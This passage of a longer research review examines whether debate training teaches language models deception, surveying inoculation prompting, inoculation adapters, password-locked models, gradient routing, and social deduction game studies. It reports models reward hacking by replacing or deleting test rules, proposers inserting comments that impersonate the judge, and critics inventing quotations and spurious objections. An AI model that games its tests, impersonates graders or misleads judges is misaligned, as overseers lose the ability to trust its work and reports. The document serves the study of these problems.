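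Tan and colleagues ran an experiment similar to the debate set-up, with two named characters in one network. They first trained a model to speak German as Alice and Spanish as Bob. When they then trained it on more German answers, all under the prompt "You are Alice", Bob still spoke Spanish. When they instead trained a fresh model only on Alice's German answers, Bob spoke German too. Every prompt in the second model's training named Alice, but nothing showed that German was specific to her. This weakens the first step of the case, because a behavior can spread beyond a cue that always accompanied it in training. Debate trains both roles at once, which gives the network a contrast to learn from, but the contrast is between answers, and both prompts call for the same kind of persuasion.

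In the comments on *Inoculation prompting*, the forum post that announced both papers, a member of Tan's group suggests pairing malicious instructions with malicious behavior and benign instructions with benign behavior. The commenter expects the model to then behave maliciously only when given malicious instructions. A developer could adapt this to debate by telling the false side that its answer is wrong and that it should mislead the judge. The developer would need to know which answer is wrong, which is possible with an answer key but not on the questions for which people want debate. The commenter speculates that imperfect labels might be enough.

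An instruction such as "if your answer is wrong, mislead the judge" could avoid the need for labels. Tan and colleagues had some success with conditional prompts like this. Half of their training examples paired insecure code with an odd string of characters that acted as a trigger. They largely prevented the trigger from working with a prompt that described the assistant as evil only when an unusual token appeared, even though the prompt did not identify the token or the bad examples. Nobody seems to have tried the equivalent in debate. It would also have a drawback, since a debater with permission to mislead will probably explore more ways of misleading.

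### Inoculation that is only a trigger

A prompt can also appear to inoculate because the model has simply learned to behave differently with and without it. Riché and Warncke found in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* that fixed training prompts, even arbitrary ones, can keep a learned trait from appearing when the prompt is absent. A reply to Mallen calls this "fake" inoculation and cites an experiment by Alex Cloud, in which a model trained to misbehave only when given a certain prompt behaved well without it. With the prompt, the model was more broadly misaligned than one trained on the same bad data with no prompt. A random string in place of the prompt worked about as well.

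A plain trigger might be good enough if the only goal is for ordinary users to receive honest answers. But the wording of debate prompts may vary too much for them to work as one. Riché and Warncke found that rephrasing the training prompts weakens the effect of inoculation, which brings back both the wanted traits and the inoculated ones. The varied wording of Arnesen and colleagues' debate prompts may similarly have helped false-side habits spread.

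### The skill remains when someone asks for it

The main objection is that inoculated models still show the trait on request. Tan and colleagues could fairly easily bring back the broad misbehavior of their insecure-code models by telling them that they were evil. More surprisingly, the instruction "You write secure code" also brought some of it back. Wichers and colleagues found that inoculation made two of their six models more likely to comply with requests for the unwanted behavior.

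A defender of the view can accept the first result, which concerns what a model does when someone asks for bad behavior, because the view is only that the model will be honest when nobody asks for it. The second result is more damaging because a request for secure code is ordinary, so misbehavior after it counts towards the disposition. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) also reports that prompts merely resembling the inoculation prompt can set off the suppressed behavior. Similarly, a debate-trained model might deceive a user who pastes in two opposing opinions and asks for the best case for one of them.

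The formula of Wichers and colleagues also implies that inoculation should do little to limit a model's skill at deception. A prompt can make a model try to mislead more often, perhaps as often as training rewards. But it cannot elicit a technique the model has not yet learned, so E is close to zero for new skills and the prompt offers no protection.

### Inoculation adapters

Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, address both problems by replacing the prompt with a removable adapter, a small set of extra weights that a developer can train without changing the original weights. They first train one adapter on data that show only the unwanted trait. They then freeze it, attach it to the model, and train a second adapter on the data that mix wanted and unwanted traits. Because the first adapter already supplies the unwanted trait, training puts less pressure on the second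 to learn it. Finally, they discard the first adapter and deploy the model with the second.

To test this on a new skill, they trained a model on French answers written in a cipher that it could not produce on request, aiming to teach it French without the cipher. Inoculation prompting did not prevent the model from learning the cipher, as the formula would suggest. With inoculation adapters, the model learned to answer in French without reliably learning the cipher, even though the training data contained no unencoded French.

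Riché and colleagues also looked for prompts that trigger the unwanted trait without containing a request for it. After inoculation with a prompt about a malicious, evil assistant, models misbehaved when told they were *not* malicious or evil, and when a prompt used the word "evil" in a harmless sentence. The basic adapter created no new triggers in three set-ups. An automated search through long conversations also found none, which they regard as weak evidence that few exist. A random adapter of the same size gave no protection, so the protection depends on what the adapter has learned.

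The basic adapter also made models learn less of the wanted trait. Two variants that adjust the adapter's strength during training preserved more of it but let some triggers return. Averaged over nine set-ups, the adapters offered a better trade-off than the alternatives, but the size of the advantage is uncertain.

Applying this to debate would mean training one adapter to argue misleadingly, attaching it while a second learns to debate, and then removing the first. But misleading argument may be hard to separate from good argument. When Wichers and colleagues tried to teach a model empathy while inoculating it against playfulness, they suppressed both, because playful responses also tended to be empathetic. Misleading and good argument probably overlap at least as much. The developer would also again need to know which side is false, in order to attach the misleading adapter only there,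 because attaching it in every debate would make the honest side mislead during training too.

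## The view that the skill cannot be confined, and that the skill is what matters

The overlap between misleading and good argument would make a removable adapter hard to train. It also supports a more pessimistic view of debate, in which the training makes a model a better liar even if the developer succeeds in making it honest by default. The customer-service experiment showed that a line of instruction can change a default. The harm then depends on how well the lies work, so the skill matters more than the default.

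### The parts of a good lie

Misleading a judge takes at least four abilities. The debater has to estimate what the judge believes, invent something false but plausible, keep its later statements consistent with the invention, and prepare for the opponent's reply. The table shows how each applies to the story of the travelling family, again assuming the missionary answer is true.

| Ability | Defending the money answer (false) | Defending the missionary answer (true) |
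|---|---|---|
| Modelling the judge's beliefs | Work out which doubts would turn the judge away from the missionaries | Work out why money seems plausible to the judge |
| Inventing plausible falsehoods | Construct a financial motive from details that do not support one | Not needed, though it helps to recognise such a construction |
| Staying consistent | Keep later claims compatible with the invented motive and with anything the opponent can quote | Keep later claims compatible with the story |
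| Anticipating rebuttal | Explain away the passages about the mission before the opponent quotes them | Deal with the passages about money before the opponent quotes them |

Inventing facts is the only skill unique to arguing the false side. Staying consistent is also harder on that side, because a liar has to remember both the story and the departures from it, while an honest debater can go back to the text.

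Modelling beliefs is the ability that psychologists connect most closely with deception. As *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) explains, a deliberate deceiver has to treat another person's mistaken belief as a step in its own plan. In one test, a burglar asks where an expensive item is. GPT-4 consistently suggested pointing to a different room. Sending the burglar to the wrong room requires keeping track of what he does not know, but so does directing a lost visitor to the right one. Persuasion is similar: *AI Deception* (2025), a survey, counts it among the abilities that carry out a deception, and notes that teachers and negotiators need it too. (Language models may need less belief modelling than people do, if they can persuade without planning around a listener's beliefs, as *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) holds.)

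Some evidence that honest players benefit from these abilities comes from Werewolf, a party game in which a few players are secretly werewolves and the villagers try to identify them and vote them out. In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) had untrained models play as villagers and prompted them to estimate who the werewolves were, to plan how to influence the other players, or to do both. With both prompts, the win rate of Qwen2.5-7B rose from 24% to 37%. For Qwen3-4B, planning influence alone lowered the win rate from 21% to 12%, but both together raised it to 34%. Planning influence seems to help only a player who has a reasonable idea of who the werewolves are. A werewolf also has to read and influence the other players to make them suspect someone else.

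Training puts little pressure on a network to store such abilities twice. If some weights estimate the judge's beliefs, better estimates raise the reward under both prompts, and updates from both roles improve the same weights. A second copy for the false side would take up capacity without raising the reward further. Nobody seems to have checked this by examining the internals of a debate-trained network, and the two roles could interfere with each other enough to make separate storage worthwhile.

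If the abilities are shared, honest debating alone could make a model a much better liar. Suppose that a lie works only if all four abilities succeed, each independently with a probability of 0.6. The lie then works 0.6⁴ ≈ 13% of the time. If practice on the honest side raises the three shared abilities to 0.9, the lie works 0.9³ × 0.6 ≈ 44% of the time, even though the model is no better at inventing falsehoods. Training on the false side might raise invention to 0.9 as well, and the lie would then work 0.9⁴ ≈ 66% of the time. A perfect gate on invention would prevent only the rise from 44% to 66%.

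### A prompt controls use, not possession

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* distinguishes between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it does well on typical inputs, and possesses it if some reasonable prompt makes it do well. A reasonable prompt may ask the model to imitate a professional translator, for instance, but may not include a dictionary. A debate prompt that switches misleading argument on and off therefore affects only what the model exhibits. A model can also exhibit only a small part of what it possesses. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives*, models used fewer kinds of deception when they lied under an incentive alone than when they were instructed to lie.

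In 2024, researchers used password-locked models to test how firmly a prompt can lock a skill away. They trained models of about 7 billion parameters to imitate strong answers when the question came with a password and a much weaker model's answers when it did not. The tasks were programming, mathematics, multiple-choice questions, and critiques explaining why a piece of code is wrong. The researchers then tried to recover the strong answers without the password.

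On the tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. The multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations. Training on one subject usually unlocked others too, even when each subject had its own password. Critiques, the task closest to debate, also improved after very few demonstrations, but when the demonstrations were reference critiques, performance stayed well below the level reached with the password.

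Reinforcement learning recovered most of the performance on programming and critiques without demonstrations, using only a score of right or wrong, provided that the locked model's answers were good enough to start from. It did worse on mathematics, where the weak answers were so poor that the model rarely produced a correct one. Someone who wants convincing lies could use the same method, with the score being whether a listener is persuaded.

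A debate template would probably confine the skill less well than these passwords did. The researchers trained their models to answer badly without the password, whereas debate training never rewards a model for arguing badly outside a debate. However, the password-locked models had practised the strong answers specifically, which may have made those answers unusually easy to recover. A skill that training spread over many situations could be harder to bring out. Still, inoculated traits also return on request, which fits the same pattern of the underlying skill remaining available when the prompt changes.

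### Putting a capability where a developer can delete it

If a prompt cannot remove a skill, a developer might instead keep it in weights that can come out after training. Gradient routing, which Alex Cloud and others introduced in 2024, lets the label on a training example decide which weights the example may change. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, used a version of it to remove biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. In each layer they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 other units for biology. If Δ is the change that ordinary training would make, an article with the biology label produced

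θ_biology ← θ_biology + Δ_biology, θ_rest ← θ_rest.

For some of the other articles, they switched the reserved weights off so that the rest of the network learned to work without them. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero.

To see how deep the removal went, they measured how much retraining would undo it. A model whose knowledge of biology had been removed by a conventional unlearning method, which edits a network after training, recovered it within 50 steps of fine-tuning. The routed model took 350 steps, as many as a model that had never seen the articles on biology, medicine, chemistry or the environment. The method also worked when some labels were missing. In a smaller model that was meant to forget Spanish, up to 40% of the Spanish text had no label, yet the remaining weights learned only as much as they would from ordinary training on 0.5% to 2% of that text. Once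 the reserved weights had specialised in Spanish, unlabelled Spanish text mostly changed those weights too.

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 5 billion parameters with a separate removable module for each of several subjects, such as virology and cybersecurity. Removing a module was about as robust to retraining as leaving the subject out of the training data.

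Their results also show why this may not work for lying. In one experiment they trained a small model on children's stories sorted by topic. A model that had never seen the stories about deadlines could still predict them as well as an ordinary model does after 65% of its training. Deleting a module for those stories gave a similar figure, 61%. A model uses most of the same abilities for a story about a deadline as for any other story, so deleting them would damage everything else. Roland and colleagues warn that a clean separation may be impossible when capabilities overlap substantially. The removable share grew with the size of the model, which is encouraging for virology, where larger models learn many specialised facts. But if the four-part account of lying is right, much less of the skill of lying is specialised.

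Both studies removed knowledge models had learned from text. Ward, Hu and colleagues (*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, 2026) applied routing to behavior that a model learns from rewards, as a debater does. They trained Qwen3-8B on arithmetic puzzles in which it could cheat by replacing the test with one that always passes, deleting a rule from the test, or swapping in an easier puzzle. Their monitor recognized only the first kind of cheating. When they penalized that kind, the model learned to delete the rule instead, and did so on about 26% of attempts.

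With routing, the researchers left the reward unchanged and used the monitor only to decide which weights to update. They added two adapters to a frozen model; attempts that the monitor flagged changed only one adapter, and other attempts changed both. The full model came to cheat on up to 38% of attempts, but after they removed the adapter that had learned from flagged attempts, it cheated on about 1.6%, less than the 4.7% before this training. It also solved more puzzles than before. The method can fail if the model learns useful skills in the adapter that the developer later removes, or if cheating becomes so common that the model never practises the real task.

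In another experiment, Ward and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on recorded programming sessions, half of which contained cheating, and explicitly asked it to cheat on 99 new tasks. After routing and removal, the model never cheated, while the original model and one trained only on honest sessions each cheated on roughly 30% of the tasks. The routed model had probably not lost the ability to cheat, because it still contained the original model's frozen weights, which could produce cheating on their own. Ward and colleagues present the result as evidence of a reduced propensity, and note that ignoring such a request may not be desirable. The existing method that most resembles a gate for debate has therefore been shown to confine a disposition, even against a direct request, but not a skill.

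### Separate weights for the false side

A capability gate for debate could follow the same design. The developer would freeze the original model and add an adapter for each side. A debater on the honest side would use and update only the honest adapter. A debater on the false side would use both adapters but update only the false one, which the developer would delete before deployment. With more compute, the developer could instead train two complete networks and deploy only the honest one.

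Nobody appears to have built either version for deception. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes something close to the reverse, in which the removable weights are an adapter containing an honest persona. The adapter is switched on after the main model answers so that the persona can review the answer, and switching it off restores the original model. This makes separate weights for separate roles look practical.

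The cipher experiment with inoculation adapters comes closest to confining a new skill. However, Riché and colleagues report that even unprotected training on 50,000 examples produced answers that decoded to only low-quality French. It is therefore unclear whether an adapter could hold back a skill that training teaches well, as debate training might teach misleading argument.

A false-side adapter would again need labels for the false answers, though incomplete labels might be enough. When Roland and colleagues labelled only half of their data, their model still predicted text on the removed subjects only as well as an ordinary model does after 60% of its training. A model trained without the labelled half predicted that text as well as an ordinary model does after 85%. But in debate, labels would be missing for the hardest questions, which may require the most sophisticated false arguments.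 Ward and colleagues' monitor had a systematic gap of this kind, and the cheating it could not detect never became common. They suggest that the model had no need to explore such cheating because the detectable kind already earned the reward, but a debater assigned a false answer to an unlabelled question has no such easy alternative.

Even with perfect labels, the honest adapter would learn to read the judge, stay consistent and anticipate rebuttals. In the earlier calculation, deleting the false adapter would lower the success rate of lies from 66% to 44%, not to 13%. Anyone retraining the model to lie would then only have to restore its ability to invent. The developer could remove the remaining skill at lying only by deleting abilities that the honest debater also uses.

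### A skill fitted to one opponent

The argument so far assumes that a model that gets better at misleading one listener also gets better at misleading others. *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (He, Li and colleagues, November 2026) gives some reason to doubt this. The researchers trained models on games where a hidden side, such as the werewolves, has to avoid discovery by a majority. The rules determine who wins, so the reward needs no judge.

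They first fine-tuned Qwen3-4B to imitate the winning moves of three stronger models, then trained it with reinforcement learning on three games, Werewolves, Undercover and Insider. The model being trained took one seat, fixed copies of the fine-tuned model played its teammates, and Gemma-3-27B played the opposing side. Each update used 36 starting positions, and the model played each one eight times so that training could compare different ways of playing the same position. In the tests, the trained model played a whole side in these three games and in three new ones, Spyfall, Resistance and Chameleon. Its opponents were Gemma and Qwen3.8-27B, which it had not played against in training. The table gives its win rates over all six games.

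| Side played, and opponent | Untrained | After imitation | After 180 updates | After 240 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden side, against Gemma | 45.8% | 51.9% | 74.4% | 63.9% |
| Hidden side, against Qwen3.8 | 26.7% | 37.5% | 37.5% | 35.6% |
| Majority side, against Gemma | 26.1% | 44.4% | 61.1% | 66.4% |
| Majority side, against Qwen3.8 | 30.8% | 40.8% | 57.2% | 54.2% |

Over 180 updates, the hidden side gained more than 22 percentage points against Gemma and nothing against Qwen3.8. Each figure comes from 360 games, so chance could hide a gain of up to about seven points against Qwen3.8, but not one of 22. Qwen3.8 may be harder to fool, but the majority side gained about 16 points against it, nearly the same as against Gemma. He et al. conclude that the learned deception adapts to the training opponent.

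This result counts against the claim that honest and deceptive argument share most of their skill. Against unfamiliar opponents, the same weights became better at the honest role of finding hidden players, but no better at the deceptive role of hiding. The majority side may have mainly learned to coordinate its votes, which is of little use to a lone spy, or the hidden side may have been limited by its ability to make things up.

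The skill did generalize in some respects, though. Imitation raised the hidden side's win rate against Qwen3.8 by almost 11 points, so deceptive play learned from several strong players did carry over to an unfamiliar opponent. Some of this gain may come from speaking more coherently. Reinforcement learning also helped in new games against the familiar opponent, Gemma. Across both sides, the win rate in the three new games rose from 39.7% after imitation to 54.4% after 180 updates. The model won 52 of 60 games as spies in Resistance, which it had never trained on.

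These gains were fragile. In ten further runs with a lighter training recipe, the win rate in the new games averaged only 45.8%. When the main run continued to 240 updates, the model won more of the training games, but its win rate in the new ones fell to 44.7%. Most of the decline was in the hidden roles, where the Resistance spies won only 27 of 60 games. An attempt at self-play, the usual method in debate, collapsed near update 90, when the model began to produce endless text.

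Training also changed how the hidden side misled others. Over the first 180 updates, the share of its speeches that accused a player it knew to be innocent rose from 22% to 34%, while known falsehoods fell from 13% to 8%. An accusation is harder to refute from the game record than a false statement of fact. He and colleagues found a similar shift in assistant dialogues where the model had a reason to conceal bad news, such as a faulty product. Between imitation and update 240, outright falsification fell from 47% to 31% of dialogues and partial lies rose from 27% to 45%, while truthful answers did not change significantly. So the style of deception spread beyond the games, even though the advantage did not carry over to a new opponent.

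The October 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues raises a different doubt, about whether models can learn these games from wins and losses at all. They trained models on six social deduction games with a reward of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. In Werewolf, the average reward peaked at about 0.88 and ended near 0.38. In Avalon, it rose only from about 0.23 to 0.39. Training succeeded most clearly in Secret Hitler, where elections and policies reveal more about who is on which side. It is hard to tell from a single result at the end of a long game which remark helped. A similar reward may have worked better for He and colleagues because they started from imitation and compared repeated games from the same position.

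More specific rewards worked better. In One Night Werewolf, Zhang and colleagues trained models to play the Minion, who knows who the werewolf is and wins if the werewolf escapes. They rewarded the Minion for getting the other players to vote for an innocent player of its choice. The share of votes for this target rose by 28.7 percentage points for DeepSeek-7B, by 11.8 for Qwen2.5-7B and by only 2.1 for Qwen3-4B.

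The reward in debate training is closer to the Minion's than to a simple win-loss reward, at least with the graded scoring of Arnesen and colleagues, which could give credit even to a losing speech. The weak results from win-loss rewards are therefore little evidence that debate training would fail to teach deception.

### If the skill is shared but fitted to one judge

Debate training usually relies on one unchanging judge, so a debater on the false side may, like the hidden players, become much better at convincing that judge but hardly better at convincing anyone else. The DeepMind critic that won through length alone had found a weakness in its judge that a human reader might not share. The shared abilities could still improve, but a rising win rate in training would overstate how much more dangerous the model had become to other listeners. To measure s for those listeners, a developer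 has to test the model's best lies on judges not used in training.

A poor result on such a test would not amount to a capability gate, because the result would depend on who is listening rather than on whether anyone has assigned a false side. If a company used the same judge model to review its AI systems' work, a debate-trained model could exploit the judge's weaknesses outside any debate. Against an unfamiliar listener, s may be low when the elicitation budget B is small but rise quickly once someone trains the model against that listener, because the model already has the abilities that all persuasion needs. How quickly s would rise is unknown, because He and colleagues did not continue training their model against Qwen3.8.

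Developers also have good reason to make the skill less narrow. A verdict that depends on one judge's quirks is a poor guide to the truth, and an obvious remedy is to train with many different judges. He et al. suggest that a model may need a varied pool of opponents to learn deceptive strategies that transfer. A developer who varied the judges to make debate more reliable might therefore also produce a model that can mislead a wider range of people.

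## The view that no debater should be assigned a false answer

A developer who hopes to gate deception starts with a network that has already been rewarded for misleading arguments. It might be better never to reward such arguments. If debaters choose their own answers, none has to defend a false one, and there may be little deception to gate.

### Why Irving and colleagues wanted a free choice

Irving and colleagues state the principle in a heading, "No one is forced to lie". They do not think anyone can specify in advance what counts as fooling the judge, which a designer would have to do to reward a player for it. Such a reward would also explicitly train the network to deceive. They hope that if players have a free choice, the most convincing move will be to reveal a subtle argument or counterargument rather than resort to "misleading salesmanship".

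Under their rules, a debater with a weak case has better options than bluffing. It can adopt its opponent's answer, or it can admit ignorance, which the judge should reward if the debater shows that the question is too hard to settle within the debate. Bluffing is risky because the judge should punish any misleading statement that the opponent exposes, and one exposed flaw can lose the debate.

Scoring also affects the incentive to bluff. Suppose an honest debater with a weak case can leave the judge 40% convinced. A bluff leaves the judge 90% convinced if it works, which happens 30% of the time, and 10% convinced if the opponent exposes it. If the judge only names a winner, the honest debater always loses and the bluffer wins 30% of the time. If the reward is the judge's degree of conviction, the honest debater earns 0.40 and the bluffer averages only 0.34. Irving and colleagues suggest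 graded scores for this reason, though such scores require more information from the judge.

Debaters who choose their own answers can still lie. Both copies of the network could say that the family in the story are missionaries and compete to give the best evidence. But one of them may say that the family wants money, and training will reinforce that wrong answer if it wins more often with this judge. Still, debaters who choose have a reason to defend wrong answers only on questions the judge tends to get wrong, whereas assigning sides makes half of all speeches defend a wrong answer, however good the judge is.

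Those fewer lies may be more harmful, though, because the debater told them without being instructed to. On the persona theory of Marks and colleagues, an unrequested falsehood is much stronger evidence of a dishonest character than a requested one, so the dishonesty should spread further. A gate would also have no assignment to trigger it. Letting debaters choose their answers is therefore worthwhile only if the judge rarely makes mistakes that a debater can learn to exploit.

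### The worry about training for convincingness

Irving and colleagues concede that training a very capable system to be as convincing as possible sounds like training it to deceive. They considered making the game less adversarial by rewarding both agents when both are honest, but rejected the idea because nobody has a prior definition of honesty that could determine the reward. The agents could therefore collude by telling consistent-sounding lies. Two copies of one network that told the same lie would both be rewarded, and neither would gain by exposing the other, whereas a zero-sum game would reward an agent for exposing the lie.

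They add that ordinary reinforcement learning agents can already learn to fool their reward functions, so the problem is not unique to debate. This is a fair defense of debate against the alternatives, but it does not show that debate is safe. The problem still motivates research such as *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which starts from the observation that an incentive to persuade the judge may not always favor the truth.

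### What happened when one player had to attack

Experiments in 2026 tested part of the original idea: the proposer chose its answer freely, but the critic was rewarded only for attacking it.

Kenton and colleagues tested whether a critic reduces reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward without doing the task well. Their judge solved about 66% of the problems on its own. They compared debate with training on the correct answers and with a baseline in which the same judge scored the proposer's solutions without hearing a critic.

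| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge after a debate | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the correct answers. The difference of two percentage points is small, and Kenton and colleagues warn that their statistics overstate its certainty by treating repeated attempts at one question as independent. They consider it more important that accuracy stayed near its peak under debate but fell in the baseline as training continued. A developer without an answer key would not know when to stop training before accuracy fell.

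The change in the proposer's behavior is better evidence for the view. In the baseline, the proposer learned to insert comments into its solutions that impersonated the judge or the critic. It did this in about 90% of solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in almost all of them by 60%. With a real critic, the proposer did not develop the same tricks, though it still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed. So the solutions, which are the part of the exchange that users would receive, were less manipulative than in the baseline.

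In a concurrent project, which Kenton and colleagues compare with their own, researchers trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on easier mathematics problems, with a weaker 8-billion-parameter Llama model as the judge. The proposer's accuracy rose, but the critic learned to make harsh and spurious attacks. In a version with four turns, the critic sometimes called the solution correct in its first speech and then condemned it in its last, when the proposer could no longer reply. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions.

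The proposer improved while its judge got worse, which can happen when the judge still accepts correct solutions more often than wrong ones. Suppose the critic is so aggressive that the judge accepts only 20% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones. A correct solution still receives four times as much reward as a wrong one on average, so training favors it. A debate can therefore produce a more accurate proposer and a more misleading critic at the same time, and the proposer's accuracy alone would not reveal the problem.

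### How the false side comes back

At the peak accuracy of the DeepMind debates, the solution would be correct in about three debates out of four, putting the critic on the false side. Roughly half of the training data came from the critic's role, so about 37% of all the data would be attacks on correct solutions. With assigned sides the figure is 50%, which is not very different. The share of attacks on correct solutions also grows as the proposer improves, because a critic facing a proposer that is right 95% of the time would almost always have to argue for something false.

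The reward explains why the critic stopped conceding. If the solution is correct and the critic says so, all eight of the judge's votes go to the proposer and the critic receives 0. If the critic instead raises a petty objection and wins one vote, it receives 1/8. The DeepMind runs sampled several critiques of the same solution, so an update that compares them will favor the objection. Graded scoring does not help here, because it protects honesty only when an honest speech can score above 0.

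One published debate contains such an objection. The problem is to find the values of x for which three logarithms form a geometric sequence, and the proposer correctly answers 64 and 1/4. Its method requires treating a first term of zero separately, and it checks that case. The critic nevertheless claims to find a "single, outcome-changing error" in how the proposer handles it. The judge works through the algebra and rejects the objection. In debates with a judge that could not reason at length, the critic routinely invented quotations from the proposer's solution or falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the problem, and the judge was easily swayed.

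Some of these attacks may have been sincere mistakes. In a separate run, Kenton and colleagues used correct answers to train the same starting model to tell right solutions from wrong ones, and it learned to do this reasonably well. The debating critic may therefore have been able to recognise many of the correct solutions it attacked, which makes deception plausible but does not establish what the critic believed in any particular debate. Invented quotations are harder to explain as mistakes, since the critic had access to the proposer's text.

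### Two prompts for the critic, and a prompt to lie

Kenton and colleagues tried to keep the critic honest through instructions. Under their "Honest Broker" prompt, the critic's "primary duty is to the truth, not to winning at any cost", and misleading the judge would be a failure of its role. The alternative "Incentive-Aligned" prompt asks for an attack, but a critic that finds no error can direct the judge to the part that most needs checking, without suggesting that the solution is correct. The critic can therefore do its job honestly even when the solution is right.

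The critic ended up behaving the same way under both prompts, but the prompts might still affect what the network learns about other contexts. By the reasoning behind inoculation prompting, the Honest Broker prompt is about the worst choice, because it explicitly instructs the network to be truthful while the reward trains it to mislead the judge. The Incentive-Aligned prompt should be somewhat safer, even though it sounds less honest.

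Kenton and colleagues also ran the reverse test, instructing players to deceive. In one prompt, they told the proposer to solve the problem, hide a subtle mistake in its solution and give a wrong final answer. At first the proposer complied, sometimes so clumsily that it wrote "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer" where the judge could see it. During training it learned to ignore the instruction, probably because a correct solution was the easiest way to convince the judge, and its accuracy reached about the same peak as in ordinary debates. Accuracy also recovered in the baseline without a critic, so the change does not depend on debate.

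In one set of runs with the weakened judge, the critic received a matching prompt that told it to defend wrong solutions and discredit correct ones, and allowed it to lie. Training did not stop it from inventing arithmetic errors. When the solution was correct, the instruction and the reward both favored an attack, so the critic had little pressure to change. The judge performed worse than in ordinary debates, but the proposer's accuracy improved about as much.

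The reward may have outweighed the instruction in both roles, since neither the proposer told to lie nor the critic told to be truthful kept following its instruction. Kenton and colleagues call prompted misalignment a relatively mild stress test because a model that had learned to deceive in earlier training might be harder to correct. The run in which the critic was told to lie also comes close to inoculation, as the reward encouraged the same deception. However, it was not designed as inoculation, and Kenton and colleagues do not report testing whether the trained network was more honest without the prompt.

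### Whether a lying critic matters

The DeepMind team accepts that the critic may lie. In a post about the experiment, Kenton and colleagues compare the critic to a highly motivated defence attorney, who argues a case as strongly as possible whatever the truth. Only the proposer's first answer reaches users, so the team regards the protocol as working correctly if that answer is accurate and aligned. An aggressive critic even helps, because it forces the proposer to write a solution that can withstand any attack.

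This is a good argument about the text that users receive, but a weaker one about the network that writes it, because the proposer and the critic share all their weights. The critic's habits could carry over into the deployed answers, or into tasks unrelated to mathematics. The argument also depends on developers discarding the critic. The same post suggests that a developer who wants to catch misbehavior could sometimes run the full debate after deployment, and then the critic's false accusations would matter directly.

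None of these studies measured deception outside the game. DeepMind measured accuracy on new problems, but they were of the same kind and the network played the same role. A correct answer can also rest on flawed reasoning. Kenton and colleagues list the connection between debate training and deception as future work. They mainly hope for an indirect benefit to alignment, in which accurate rewards would keep a model from learning to cheat in training, and so from generalising cheating into broader misalignment. That is plausible for the proposer, but the same reasoning predicts harm for the critic, which earned rewards for persuading the judge of errors that did not exist.

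### Giving the critic a reason to agree

The most direct remedy is to make spurious criticism costly. Suppose the critic receives 0 for agreeing with the solution, 1 for an attack that succeeds and −λ for one that fails. If an attack succeeds with probability p, it pays on average only when

p − λ(1 − p) > 0, or p > λ/(1 + λ).

In the DeepMind runs λ was effectively zero, so any chance of success made attacking worthwhile. The chance has to exceed one half with λ = 1 and three quarters with λ = 3. A critic facing a correct solution would then usually do best to agree, if the judge is hard to fool.

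The penalty also discourages true criticism that the judge finds hard to follow. If a real flaw would persuade the judge only 40% of the time, a critic with λ = 1 will not raise it. This could happen often. When Kenton and colleagues rewarded a critic for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, whichever way it went, the critic improved only slowly. They suspect that the judge was too hard to persuade or its votes too noisy. Their preliminary debates that allowed draws did no better than the baseline without a critic, perhaps because a critic that can easily avoid contesting an answer puts too little pressure on the proposer.

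Elasky and colleagues provide the best evidence that a critic can be useful without having to attack. In three of their five model pairs, adding a critic that was free to agree made the judge accept 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions, while rejecting about as many correct ones as before. But their critics were not trained, so they had no chance to learn what wins.

In the comments on *When does debate help a weak judge* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a reader objects that this is no longer adversarial debate but merely "a scaffolded grader". The researchers agree that it is not adversarial, and describe a reward that might make it work in training. Players who disagree would win or lose as usual, while players who agree would both lose if they were wrong and receive nothing otherwise. This addresses the collusion that worried Irving and colleagues, but only if someone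 can tell when both players are wrong. Without an answer key, the judge would have to do this, and the debate was held because the judge is weak.

### Changing who speaks last

Simultaneous final statements would prevent a critic from saving its attack until the proposer can no longer answer. Irving and colleagues proposed simultaneous turns to make the game symmetric, though this may make it noisier or harder to learn. Even with simultaneous statements, the critic would still earn nothing by conceding. It would also still have the advantage of reading the solution before preparing its attack, while the proposer must write a solution that holds up against any attack the critic chooses.

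A related weakness is that the critic never has to give its own answer. In the digit experiment of Irving and colleagues, a liar who had to name a false digit in advance lost 88.9% of games with six pixels. When any wrong guess by the judge counted as a win for the liar, it lost only 74.4%. Requiring the critic to state its own final answer might constrain it in the same way, though a critic facing a correct solution would then have to commit to a false answer.

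Another option is to give the proposer the last word. With the weakened judge, Kenton and colleagues added a rebuttal by the proposer, which improved both the judge's verdicts and the proposer's accuracy. But the extra turn also led the proposer to adopt the critic's aggressive style, writing in capital letters and making accusations against its opponent. Word limits kept the critic from overwhelming the judge, but a critic with at most 150 words may be unable to explain a subtle error.

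In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) studied a variant of debate called the prover–estimator game. Their agents learned to exploit weaknesses in the estimator or settled into play that conveyed no useful information. They conclude that gradient-based training may not find honest play even when it is the game's equilibrium.

### Leaving the critic untrained

A developer could avoid rewarding the critic by updating the network only on the proposer's turns. Separate weights would also keep what the critic learns out of the deployed model, but an untrained critic learns nothing that needs to be kept out. The developer can then make the critic's prompt as adversarial as they like. Arcadia Alignment told the critics in *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* that they were "forbidden from conceding", even when the solution was correct.

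The group simulated training by sampling 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution. A judge scored every pair. To imitate a better-trained proposer, the researchers calculated what would happen if it drew n solutions at random, with repeats allowed, and kept the one with the highest score. If k is a solution's rank among the 50, with 50 the best, it is chosen with probability

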